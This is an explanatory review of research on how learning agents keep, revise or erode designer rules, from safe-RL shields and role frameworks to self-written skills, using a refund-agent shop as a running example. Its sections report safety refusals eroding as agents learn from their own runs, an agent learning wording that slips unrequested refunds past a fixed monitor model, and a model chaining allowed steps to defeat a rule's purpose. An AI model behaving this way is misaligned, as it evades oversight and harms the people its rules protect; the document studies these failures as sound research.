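The shield has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. Designers therefore work out in advance every state from which the agent can still keep the rule, whatever the environment does. They can start with $W_0$, all the states that are safe in themselves, and repeatedly remove those from which the environment could force the agent out:

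$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for every } e \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(s, e, a) \in W_k \,\}$$

Here $e$ is a move by the environment, $a$ is the agent's action in response, and $\delta(s, e, a)$ is the resulting state. When no more states can be removed, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent inside the remaining set.

Suppose a car can change its speed by one before each move and then travels as many squares as its new speed. To stop from speed 5, it needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 clear squares. If it kept its speed with 11 clear squares ahead, it would have 6 left after the move but still need 10 to stop, so the shield makes it brake at once. Slowing to 4 leaves 7 clear squares, and it then needs only 6.

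This protection works from the first step of training. It depends on a model of the environment, which can be coarse but must allow for everything the real environment might do. A car's designers can get such a model from physics. The shop can easily shield a rule about numbers, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. A shield for the rule about legal threats would need a model of everything a customer might type, with the threats marked.

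### Roles with adjustable hardness

A designer may also want to specify an agent's job as well as what it must never do. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) present a framework for this, MOISE+MARL, in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It combines MOISE+, an older scheme for describing organisations of agents, with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together from a shared score. These agents don't copy recorded runs, but designers could restrict agents that do in the same way.

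A MOISE+ description covers roles and the relations between them, the goals of the organisation, and the permissions and obligations that connect the two. It groups goals into missions, and a role may permit or oblige an agent to take on a mission, sometimes only for a set period. Soulé and colleagues turn this description into three functions, which the designer writes:

- The role action guide takes the agent's history and its latest observation and returns the actions that its role permits, each with a hardness between 0 and 1.
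- The role reward guide returns a penalty if the agent acts outside its role.
- The goal reward guide returns a bonus if the agent's history contains a sequence of steps that marks a goal as reached.

At each step the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the hardness $c$, the agent has to choose from its role's permitted actions. Otherwise it may choose any action at all. The agent's reward for the step is then

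$$r_t = R_t + c\,P_t + \sum_{m} v_m(t)\,\frac{B_m(h)}{1 - p_m + \epsilon}$$

$R_t$ is the ordinary reward from the task. $P_t$ is a negative number if the agent stepped outside its role and 0 if it did not. $B_m(h)$ adds up the bonuses for the goals of mission $m$, and $v_m(t)$ is 1 while the mission is in force and 0 at other times. The number $p_m$ is 0 if the role merely permits the mission and 1 if it obliges the agent to take it on, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Under an obligation the bonus is therefore divided by $\epsilon$ alone, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 would make it about a hundred times as large. (The formula printed in the paper runs the hardness scale the other way, with 1 as the loosest setting. The paper's description and results treat 1 as the strictest, as here.)

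Only a hardness of exactly 1 rules an action out. At 0.99, an agent that takes 50 steps has about a 40% chance of choosing freely at least once, and when it does, only the penalty discourages it from leaving its role.

Listing every history that should trigger a rule would be impractical, so designers can write patterns instead, like wildcards in a text search. A pattern specifies a sequence of observations and actions and how often each part may repeat. The shop could define a goal as "the customer reports a lost receipt, the agent looks up the order, and the agent asks at most two more questions".

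Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four simulations. In Predator-Prey, several hunters must work together to catch their prey. In Overcooked-AI, a chef, an assistant and a server run a kitchen. The other two simulate a warehouse with transporters and inventory managers, and a computer network that agents defend against attacks. The researchers first trained teams without roles, using the learning algorithms MADDPG, MAPPO, Q-Mix and COMA. For each simulation, they then used the highest-scoring algorithm to train new teams with roles, missions and a hardness of 1.

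| Simulation and algorithm | Score without roles | Score with roles | Role violations without roles | Role violations with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, MADDPG | 200.1 | 245.8 | 12.3% | 0% |
| Overcooked-AI, MAPPO | 348.2 | 391.2 | 7.1% | 0% |
| Warehouse, Q-Mix | 257.4 | 307.1 | 7.8% | 0% |
| Cyber-defence, COMA | 162.4 | 188.9 | 12.2% | 0% |

At a hardness of 1, the software prevents agents from violating their roles, so the zeros show only that the software worked. The higher scores are more surprising, since the restrictions could have lowered them. Soulé and colleagues suggest that roles and missions leave the agents fewer policies to search through, and the restricted teams did settle on a policy faster.

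But most of the gain seems to come from the goals. In three of the simulations, the researchers also tested a version with roles but no explicit goals. It scored 208.4 in Predator-Prey, 278.6 in the warehouse and 348.9 in the kitchen, where the team without roles had scored almost the same. If the scores include the goal bonuses, part of the gain from adding goals is just the bonuses themselves. Still, the roles did not lower the score in any of the three, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that fixed rules hurt performance.

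The experiments provide little evidence about rules of intermediate hardness. Soulé and colleagues report that violations rose as hardness fell, but their figures for a hardness of 0, 7.1% in the kitchen and 7.8% in the warehouse, are the same as for teams with no roles. They also point out that they wrote the roles to cover everything the agents could observe, so the agents never met a situation the rules had missed. Designers of a refund agent are unlikely to achieve such complete coverage.

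### Finding the roles that agents actually play

An agent can stay within its permitted actions and still do a different job from the one its designer intended. Soulé and colleagues therefore offer TEMM, a method for inferring roles and goals from runs after training.

TEMM finds the longest sequences of steps that agents' runs have in common and arranges similar runs in a tree. A sequence shared by all the runs on one branch counts as a role. To find goals, TEMM groups similar situations that the team passed through in successful runs. Goals that agents reach together make up a mission. TEMM records an obligation if the agents in a role pursue only that mission, and a permission if they sometimes pursue other goals.

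The method then measures how far each agent's behaviour lies from the inferred roles and goals. The resulting score, called organisational fit, was 0.43 to 0.50 without roles and 0.83 to 0.91 with them. Because it measures how orderly a team is, a team that had worked out its own clear division of labour could also score highly. A separate consistency score compares the inferred roles with the ones the designer assigned, and ranged from 0.76 in the cyber-defence simulation to 0.89 in the kitchen.

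TEMM still depends on human judgement, because researchers have to tune the grouping by hand and remove spurious roles. But it could help the shop by identifying patterns in the refund agent's log. For example, it might identify "apologise, refund, close" as the agent's usual routine with late parcels. A count of violations would have missed this routine because the agent broke no rule in those conversations.

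### Hard limits and soft rules

A hard limit is a rule that the software around the agent enforces, so the agent cannot break it. Shields and roles with a hardness of 1 are hard limits. Designers tell, train or reward the agent to follow a soft rule, but the agent can still break it. Examples include a line in the prompt or a penalty for leaving a role.

Hard limits stay in force however much the agent learns, as long as the software has no bugs and the agent has no way around it, but they cover only what software can check. The shop's refund tool can reject a purchase older than 30 days by comparing two dates. To block refunds that nobody requested, it would have to determine whether "this is ridiculous, I want this sorted out" is a request. A sequence of steps can also defeat a rule's purpose even though each step passes the check, as when Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a cabin to change the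 flights.

Soft rules can cover anything a designer can put into words or train into a model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent keeps one such rule, refusing harmful requests, when it learns from its own runs. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but a score for solving coding problems gives no credit for refusing, so refusal is a fair example of a purpose the score leaves out.

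Their agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model for programming. It worked for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in software projects, and distilled strategies from its runs. The researchers then put the strategies in the model's prompt, without changing its weights, and asked it for malicious code using a test called RedCode-Gen. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the three rounds to 54.4% afterward, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the model neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted.

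The comparison is between a prompt with strategies and a prompt without any, so a long passage about coding might have had some of this effect whatever it recommended. Shao and colleagues also tried telling the model that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. Refusals rose to 66.9%, which recovers a little over a quarter of the loss, and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. (The same instruction gave a partial improvement in their customer-service and medical tests.)

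Refusals also fell when an optimiser rearranged the steps of another coding agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B. Over 20 rounds, it searched for the arrangement that did best on ordinary programming exercises. The agent refused only 36.3% of malicious requests before the search and 5.6% after it. The winning arrangement looked harmless, since the agent just wrote three answers independently and a final step combined them into one. But that step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which can be the most harmful one when the request is for malicious code.

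Training the weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models that had learned by inventing and solving coding tasks, and a Llama model that had trained on its own planning tasks. All five became less safe. The researchers measured the safety of two of the Qwen models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found a gradual decline. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained on tasks chosen to address its recent failures, but did neither afterwards.

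Shao and colleagues stress that safety can fall even when the training data contain nothing openly harmful, so a designer who searched the runs for bad behaviour to remove might find none. Further safety training helped one of the models only slightly, raising its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### When a rule and a saved note disagree

A model reads written lessons as text alongside the designer's rules, so the two can contradict each other directly. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested which instruction a model follows in such cases. They used 14 open models with 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters and ran 12 of them both with and without a stage of written reasoning, for a total of 26 combinations of model and mode.

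In each test, up to five sources gave the model incompatible instructions. The sources were the operator's policy (where a designer's rules would go), a configuration file, the user, a tool's output, and a note the agent had supposedly saved in an earlier session. In one test, each source specified a different capitalization style for the names of data fields. The researchers collected almost 1.9 million replies and used ordinary code to check which instruction each reply followed.

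The operator's policy came first, in the system message, where designers normally put their rules. When one later instruction contradicted it, the policy won this often, counting only replies that followed one or the other:

| Model family | Combinations tested | Operator's policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 10 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 2 | 63% and 76% |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system messages above user messages, which probably helps, but they often took no action when instructions conflicted. If those replies are included, the larger model followed the policy 51% of the time and the smaller 35%.

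For agents that act through tools, the system message may not be the best place for a rule. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, agents followed the policy less often if it was in the system message than if it was labelled text in a user message. This held in all 26 combinations. The system message also contains the tool descriptions, so the difference could come from the policy's position relative to them.

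Laddha and colleagues found that the model followed the first of two conflicting instructions in 72% to 95% of cases when both were in the same message, but in only 23% to 63% when they came in separate messages. Designers might therefore protect their rules by adding lessons below them in the same message instead of sending the lessons later as notes. This would need testing, because the study used short invented instructions, not lessons from an agent's own runs.

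Stating priorities explicitly also helped. When instructions were numbered and the model had to follow the one with the lowest number, Qwen3.5-122B did so 95% of the time with reasoning and 76% without. But no model kept even two levels of priority in order in at least 95% of its usable replies. Models mentioned that their instructions conflicted in at most 2.92% of replies, so a shop would seldom learn from a conversation that its agent had dropped a rule.

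Laddha and colleagues measured obedience at a single moment, while Shao and colleagues measured how learning changed it over time. Most of the conflicts were over trivial matters, and large commercial models might handle them better. The results still mean that a model can follow a saved note instead of a rule in its prompt, even before learning has weakened its obedience to the rule.

### The defenders' reply

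Defenders of fixed rules can answer that these experiments had no fixed rules. The Qwen3-Coder agent could always comply with a harmful request, and its strategies made it more likely to do so. Defenders would put every important rule into software that the agent's learning cannot change. Where ordinary code can't check a rule, a second language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt could read each proposed action before it takes effect. The second model would misjudge some conversations, but it would not become more lenient as the agent learned from its successes.

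That addresses the experiments on erosion, but the agent would keep learning while the second model stayed fixed. Suppose the second model often fails to catch unrequested refunds that are worded a certain way. Those refunds go through and get five-star ratings, so the agent learns to word more of its refunds that way and breaks the rule more and more often, even though the rule itself never changes.

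For rules that have to stay soft, designers can repeat a test after every update and undo the update if the result gets worse. The refusal test exposed the damage to the Qwen3-Coder agent, and running it after each of the three rounds might have caught the fall early. This approach protects only the rules that have a test.

The most informative test would compare hard limits and soft rules under the same learning. The shop could give one refund agent its ban on unrequested refunds as text, train the ban into a second and enforce it on a third with external software. A fourth would get an unrelated text of the same length, to separate the effect of the rule from that of a longer prompt. All four would learn from the same star ratings for several rounds. After each round, staff who didn't know which agent was which would count the refunds that broke the ban, the giveaways that technically respected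 it (such as an unrequested discount code) and the good outcomes the ban prevented.

If giveaways stayed rare with the third agent and it lost few good outcomes, that would strongly support fixed rules. If its discount codes increased as fast as the other agents' refunds, the software would have enforced the wording of the ban without achieving its purpose. And if the ban often stopped the agent from helping customers who deserved a refund but hadn't known to ask, the shop would have to rewrite the ban, however well the software enforced it.

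## The case for treating the designer's rules as a draft

A shop that rewrites a ban after seeing which good outcomes it prevented is already treating its rules as a draft. People who hold the third view would make this normal practice. Designers usually know roughly what an agent should do, so an agent that starts without their rules will make predictable mistakes. But designers write the rules before they have seen many cases, which is why the receipt rule was too strict. On this view, the agent should start with the rules and depart from one only when enough successful runs go against it, though it is hard to decide how many are enough.

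### How many runs is a rule worth?

One way to decide is to state in advance how many past cases each rule counts for. Suppose the shop's designers are fairly sure that the agent should ask for a receipt. They express this as 20 imagined refund conversations, in 18 of which the agent asked. The log then supplies 70 real conversations that succeeded, and the agent asked in only 10 of them. Pooling the two gives an estimate of how often the agent should ask:

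$$\hat{p} = \frac{s\,p_0 + k}{s + n}$$

Here $p_0$ is the designers' starting value of 0.9, $s$ is the number of imagined cases, $n$ is the number of successful runs, and $k$ is the number of those runs in which the agent asked. Statisticians call the imagined cases a prior. The estimate falls from 90% to 28/90, or 31%. If the designers count the same rule as 180 of 200 cases, the estimate falls only to 190/270, or 70%.

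So the same log overturns the rule in one shop but not in another, only because the designers chose different numbers before they saw any runs. With this log, the rule stays above 50% if it counts for at least 63 cases. The other two views are the extremes of the formula. If $s$ is 0, the agent copies its log, and as $s$ grows without limit, the rule becomes fixed.

Successful runs can eventually outweigh even a strong rule that should stay. If the agent replied to all 40 legal threats a year, its successes would reduce a 200-case rule to 50% in about four years. The three or so lawsuits expected in that time would hardly affect the estimate, because the formula counts only successful runs.

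The formula also gives a harmful success as much weight as a good one. Suppose that in 30 of the 60 conversations where the agent didn't ask, it refunded people who had never bought anything. Each of those runs lowers the estimate as much as a run where the agent properly looked up the order. Without them, the estimate for the 20-case rule would be 47% instead of 31%.

Counting successes can even favour the worse option. Suppose the agent succeeded in 10 of the 12 conversations where it asked for a receipt, and in 60 of the 88 where it didn't. Asking had the higher success rate, 83% against 68%, yet most of the successes came from conversations where the agent didn't ask. To avoid this error, the shop would have to compare success rates, which means keeping the failed runs too.

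The shop wants an agent that looks up the order and asks for a receipt only if it finds nothing, not one that asks in a random 31% of conversations. To produce that agent, learning has to change the condition attached to the rule, so the rule needs parts that training can adjust.

### Rules as the starting weights of a network

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks; Towell and Shavlik, 1994) turns a set of if-then rules into a small neural network, trains the network on examples, and then extracts the revised rules from it.

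Each rule becomes a unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. An input is 1 if a condition is true and 0 if it is false, and the unit multiplies each input by a weight. Take two conditions with a weight of 4 each. If the threshold is 6, the total exceeds it only when both conditions are true, so the unit computes "and". If the threshold is 2, either condition is enough, so the unit computes "or". For $n$ conditions of weight $w$, the thresholds are

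$$\theta_{\text{and}} = \left(n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) w \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{or}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w$$

The unit passes the difference between total and threshold, $z$, through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

| Conditions true | Total | Output of "and" (threshold 6) | Output of "or" (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| One | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
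| Both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Because the outputs change smoothly, training can adjust a rule a little at a time. In the refund agent's network, a unit for "proof of purchase" might start with a threshold of 2 and a weight of 4 on "the customer has a receipt". KBANN also connects inputs that the rule does not mention, such as "the order is on record", with weights close to zero. Examples like run 1 would raise the weight on the order record. Once it reaches 4, the unit computes "receipt or order record", which is the correction the shop needed.

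Larger starting weights make the designer's rules harder to change, much as a larger number of imagined cases would. With weights of 20 instead of 4, the outputs of the "and" unit would lie within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat, so training would hardly change them.

The rules are easy to read back out while the weights stay near 4 and 0, but training often leaves weights like 3.1, 1.7 and 0.6. Towell and Shavlik dealt with this by grouping similar weights and stating each rule in the form "at least two of these three conditions are true".

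KBANN takes its rules before training starts, while RATLE (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) also accepts them later. Its agent learns from a score, using a network that estimates how valuable each action is. A person watching the agent can write advice in a simple programming language at any point, and RATLE adds it to the network as new units. Further training can strengthen the advice or cancel it. An employee who saw run 3 could tell the refund agent to look up the order when a customer has lost the receipt, without retraining the agent from the beginning.

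### The same rules as a script and as advice

Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen compared binding rules with revisable ones in *Assisting Machine Learning Through Shaping, Advice and Examples* (2011). Sixteen first-year university students each tried to produce game characters for three tasks: walking around an obstacle to a target, catching a target that moved in a circle, and collecting four targets behind two walls within a time limit. They had up to 30 minutes for each combination of task and method.

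Every student wrote complete scripts of if-then rules, which controlled the character with no learning at all. Each student also used one of three ways to help a program that evolves neural networks by keeping and varying the most successful ones:

- Advice: the student wrote short rules, and the system converted them into small networks and inserted these into the evolving ones.
- Examples: the student steered a character with the keyboard, and training pushed the networks to follow the same path.
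- Shaping: the student made the task easier at first and harder as the characters improved.

The researchers also ran evolution without help 30 times on each task. It did better than the scripts on all three tasks, but one kind of help did better still on each: examples for walking around the obstacle, advice for catching the moving target, and shaping for collecting the four targets, where students could add one target at a time.

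The moving-target task is the best comparison for designers, because scripts and advice used the same language. No script solved the task, but every student who gave advice solved it, and sooner than evolution did alone. Karpov and colleagues explain that evolution can recover from mistakes in a piece of advice and learn the rest by itself. But on the obstacle task, advice did worse than no help. The samples are also tiny, because the students were split between three methods and the researchers discarded everyone's first attempt as practice.

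### Starting from a decision tree

Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, let a designer supply a whole policy as a decision tree, which reinforcement learning then improves. They call the resulting network a ProLoNet. Each test in the tree becomes

$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(w \cdot x - c)\big)$$

where $x$ lists the numbers that describe the situation, $w$ determines which of them count, $c$ is a threshold, and $D$ is how far the network treats the test as true. Their example is a cart that must balance a pole. The designer's rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre and otherwise to move right. Only the cart's position counts, so $w$ is (1, 0, 0, 0), and $c$ is 0. If the cart is 2 units right of centre and $\alpha$ is 1, $D$ is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, and the agent moves left with that probability. (The paper also describes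 a final step that would lower this to 0.68, but its worked example leaves the step out.)

The number $\alpha$ sets how strictly the agent follows the tree. When $\alpha$ is 0, the agent acts at random, and when it is 3, the agent would move left 99.8% of the time. Training can change $\alpha$ along with the weights, thresholds and actions. It helps if the agent follows the tree somewhat loosely at the start. If it always asks for a receipt, its log will contain no runs where it didn't ask, so we can't learn from the log that the rule is too strict.

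A ProLoNet can also add conditions by training a deeper copy of the tree, with one more test in place of each final action. Where the copy makes clearer choices than the original, the agent adopts the extra test. For example, the refund agent's branch for customers without a receipt could gain a test for whether the customer has an order on record.

The hardest trial was the full game of StarCraft II against its built-in opponents:

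| Opponent | Games won with the designer's tree | Games won after training |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% |

None of the rival methods won a single game in 5,000 attempts, even against the easiest opponent. One of them first imitated the same tree, then learned from the score. The tree played poorly, but it won often enough for training to build on those wins.

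Mistakes in the draft hurt performance, though, and training cannot be relied on to repair them. In a smaller StarCraft task, the intact tree averaged 8.9 points and a random one −1.3. When Silva and Gombolay randomly reversed roughly 5% to 15% of the tree's numbers, the average dropped to between 4.1 and 5.9. In a spacecraft-landing game, trees with such errors averaged 45 to 50 points, no better than the random tree's 55, while the intact tree averaged 86.

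The designers don't need to be experts. In a separate study, 15 people, mostly computer science students, built trees from ready-made tests and actions for two drones that track wildfires. The score was the drones' distance from the fires, as a negative number. Before training, the participants' trees had a median score of −23, better than the −52 a random tree reached after training. Training improved the participants' median to −7.9.

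In all these tasks, unlike with the shop's star ratings, the score measured what the designers wanted.

### Instructions that interpret demonstrations

*Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis (Zhu, 2026), uses the designer's knowledge to determine the form of the policy and recorded runs to set its numerical values.

In Zhu's first method, Knowledge Informed Models (KIM), an expert describes a strategy in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a short program with adjustable numbers, and behavioural cloning sets those numbers. For a racing game, the expert wrote that the car should steer less as it goes faster and hardly at all near top speed. The program then contained this line:

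$$\text{steering} = w \times (\text{target heading} - \text{current heading}) \times (1 - \text{speed})$$

The demonstrations determine $w$, but whatever its value, a car at half its top speed steers half as hard as a stationary one facing the same error. Because demonstrations can't change this relationship, a few clumsy demonstrations do less harm.

In the spacecraft game, KIM needed only 15 adjustable numbers and landed successfully more often than an ordinary network with 25 times as many. In the racing game, Zhu added random noise to the controls after training. KIM kept about 65% of its reward under considerable noise, while the ordinary network lost far more. KIM also scored slightly higher than the expert's demonstrations (921.6 against 913.5). Similarly, the trimmed clones of the pilots flew more smoothly than the pilots themselves.

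The second method, INTERPRET, is for people who cannot write a full strategy in one go. They can add or remove instructions and demonstrations, watch the agent drive, and read a summary of its strategy. One participant noticed that the summary had a variable called "border" for sharp corners, and then used the word in an instruction about when to accelerate.

Zhu tested INTERPRET with 34 people, after excluding four who didn't finish and one whose result was extremely poor. Half gave instructions and demonstrations. The other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary network. All could continue until satisfied, and could earn a bonus if their car was fast.

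On the track used for training, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, with average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. But the group that gave instructions used 44% less demonstration data. Their cars also coped better with conditions that they had not trained for:

| Condition | Speed advantage with instructions |
|---|---|
| Unseen tracks | 8.1 |
| Awkward starting positions | 8.5 |
| Noisy controls | 11.0 |

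All three differences were statistically significant, but the size of the differences is uncertain because each group had only 17 people. The advantage on unseen tracks could plausibly be anything from 1.8 to 14.4. Zhu also reused the participants' demonstrations with a program the language model had written without their instructions. This program did worse, so the advantage did not come only from what the model already knew about driving.

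Instructions cannot override a demonstration. If someone writes "go fast" but drives slowly, the agent learns that the slow speed counts as fast, and it can't use an instruction such as "go faster than my demonstrations". Likewise, if a shop told its agent to "refund promptly when the claim is genuine", the agent would learn what counts as genuine from the demonstrations. Designers who use this approach must therefore build into the program's structure anything they don't want the agent to learn from demonstrations.

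### What an agent learned about running a meeting

Customer service depends on rules written in sentences, and *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to that setting. It studies an AI facilitator that joins online conversations between three people. Experts wrote separate instructions for three tasks: discussing a policy, negotiating how to split some money, and agreeing on a charity. 144 groups completed all three tasks with facilitators that followed these instructions.

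A language model then read a large part of the transcripts, along with the participants' ratings and comments, and wrote one playbook for all three tasks. It started with an empty playbook and revised it over 30 rounds. In each round, a second model compared the facilitator's choices under the new playbook with those under the previous one. The second model also judged which rules had helped or hurt, so that one bad reply didn't count against every rule that contributed to it.

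The final playbook had 53 rules. Liu and colleagues compared them with the experts' instructions:

| Relation to the experts' instructions | Rules |
|---|---|
| Matched an expert instruction | 11 |
| Kept the behaviour but changed when or how far it applies | 19 |
| Had no expert counterpart | 23 |

Most of the changed rules are more exact about timing. The experts had told the facilitator not to disrupt a productive discussion. Under the playbook, it stays silent while messages come quickly, holds back after one participant asks another a question, and waits longer after a controversial claim. Some new rules cover what to do when a participant leaves early, which the experts had not addressed. The facilitator then points out who has left, drops any agreement that is no longer possible, and helps the others finish.

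A judge model compared the playbook's choices with those of the expert-instructed facilitators on 736 decisions, all from recorded conversations that the system had not learned from. It rated the playbook's choices better 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The judge had matched the majority view of human raters on 80% of 50 test decisions.

Liu and colleagues tried the playbook with 154 new groups. Reported friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and the facilitator spoke about 25% less often. The groups' success at the tasks did not change significantly, although the share of negotiated deals with a valid split fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. Part of that drop came from deals that left some of the money unallocated. The playbook no longer included the experts' rule about splitting the money into whole dollars, which might explain some of these errors. The comparison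 was not randomised, and the new participants expected less of AI facilitators from the start.

The learning model never saw the experts' instructions, so it did not revise them. The researchers found the overlap only when they later compared those instructions with what the model had learned. The result still suggests which revisions a draft would need, because many of the experts' ideas were sound but lacked a condition, as the receipt rule did. Starting from the experts' text might also have preserved the lost safeguards, but testing this properly would require running the same learning from both starting points.

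### Rules that go out of date

A correct rule can also become wrong. Suppose the shop starts selling through another company's website, and those orders don't appear in the shop's records. The order lookup stops working for those customers, but dozens of old successes still count in its favour.

The shop could give older runs less weight. If each new run reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, the log never counts for more than 50 runs, and recent runs soon dominate it. But the imagined cases behind the designer's rule keep their full weight unless the shop chooses to discount them too. If one successful run in seven still includes the question, a 200-case receipt rule would settle permanently at about 75%. A shop that wants its agent to adapt quickly therefore needs weaker starting rules as well.

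In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (September 2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested whether current agents revise outdated rules. The agents traded in a simulated market and could update their written memories or skills after each episode. In one set of trials, a pattern held for three episodes and then reversed for two. After each update, the researchers froze a copy of the agent's notes and tested it on an unseen episode that followed the new pattern.

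No method revised its rules reliably. Some improved, but no improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. SkillBoost, which tests several rewrites of a skill before adopting one, scored 0.28 below an agent without notes before the first reversed episode. It rose to 0.38 above that agent after one update and fell back to the same level after the next. SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a single document, got worse after the first reversed episode and recovered after the second.

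Lin and colleagues also compared two kinds of memory that differ in how much evidence a lesson needs. One uses a lesson after a single episode. The other waits until two episodes have suggested the same strategy in the same conditions. All the scores are relative to an agent without notes:

| Test | Lesson needs one episode | Lesson needs two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes similar to earlier ones | −0.46 | −0.04 |
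| New episodes with altered information or opponents | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Improvement after one reversed episode | +0.47 | −0.03 |
| Improvement after two reversed episodes | +0.72 | −0.18 |

Waiting for a second episode seems to have kept out some bad lessons, but it also made the agent slow to adapt. The quicker memory's improvement looks large because it started from −0.63, but it ended only 0.09 above the agent without notes. Agreement between two episodes also doesn't mean the strategy worked well in either, since two unrequested refunds would be enough to establish the lesson from run 2.

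Checks against old tasks can also protect an outdated rule. In one case, a rewrite raised the score on the new task by 12.1 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. SkillBoost rejected it because too many test cases had become worse. Another rewrite did better on the old tasks but much worse on the new one. It had the highest average of all, so without the limit on worsened cases, SkillBoost would have adopted a skill suited to a market that no longer existed.

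Narrowing a rule is sometimes better than keeping or dropping it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a system that looks for cases where each proposed rule fails before adopting it. One rule told a calendar agent to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. In tests, the agent also edited the existing event when the user wanted to create a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder, so the system narrowed the rule to the cases it suited. The system adopted another rule, on booking round-trip flights, after it passed all 16 tests. That is modest evidence, since a rule that fails 17% of the time would still pass 16 independent tests about one time in 20.

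In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent's belief about its environment similarly becomes a rule only after independent evidence supports it, and later counterexamples can cancel it. This method suits the factual assumptions behind a designer's rule. For example, a failed lookup is a counterexample to the belief that the shop's records cover every purchase. But the shop passes legal threats to staff because it wants to avoid lawsuits, and successful runs can't refute that aim. Designers could therefore write down each rule's purpose separately from its factual assumptions, and let the agent revise only those assumptions from experience.

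## Do lessons learned from success match rules written by experts?

If an agent can learn from its own runs whatever an expert would have told it, designers lose one of their main reasons for writing rules. Several studies from 2026 test this with skills, mostly on versions of the same tasks, but their results range from self-written skills that make an agent perform worse to learned skills that outperform those written by experts.

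### What experts' skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) collects 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with skills that contributors wrote or took from public collections, and with a fixed program that passes or fails the agent's output. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it. Each configuration attempted every task three times with the experts' skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

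In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and gave the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. An automatic check kept answers out of the skills by rejecting any that included expected outputs or commands from the solution, and agents had to find the right skill themselves.

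The average gain is probably higher than most designers would see, because reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and used only skills from the top quarter by quality. Those skills had an average rating of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while the longest added only 0.7, though just five tasks had skills that long.

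### Writing a skill before and after an attempt

Li and colleagues also had three configurations write their own skills:

| Configuration | No skills | Own skills | Experts' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. One session read the task and wrote the skills, under instructions not to solve it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with them. Because the agents wrote the skills before any attempt, the experiment tests whether a model does better after writing down what it already knows, not what it learns from success.

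Some of the loss was unrelated to the skills' content. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Claude Code had to write the skills and solve the task in the same run, and on one task writing the skills used up the whole run. The agent had already produced a correct file but had put it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to be solving the task yet.

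Other skills gave bad advice. One stated that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres, so the agent converted the units and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's skill warned against exactly that assumption. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the advice was more defensible than the score suggested.)

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills after attempting 75 of the SkillsBench tasks, with every agent running on GPT-5.5. Each agent first tried a task without skills. If the run was usable, the agent turned it into a skill and attempted the same task five more times. A task that yielded no skill counted as zero.

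Under these conditions, Codex gained 2.7 points from its own skills, but with the same model it had lost 11.3 points in SkillsBench. The researchers' own agent, MUSE, rose from 47.0% to 53.4% with its own skills and reached 59.7% with experts' skills. The two studies differ in other ways, but learning from a run seems to have turned Codex's loss into a small gain.

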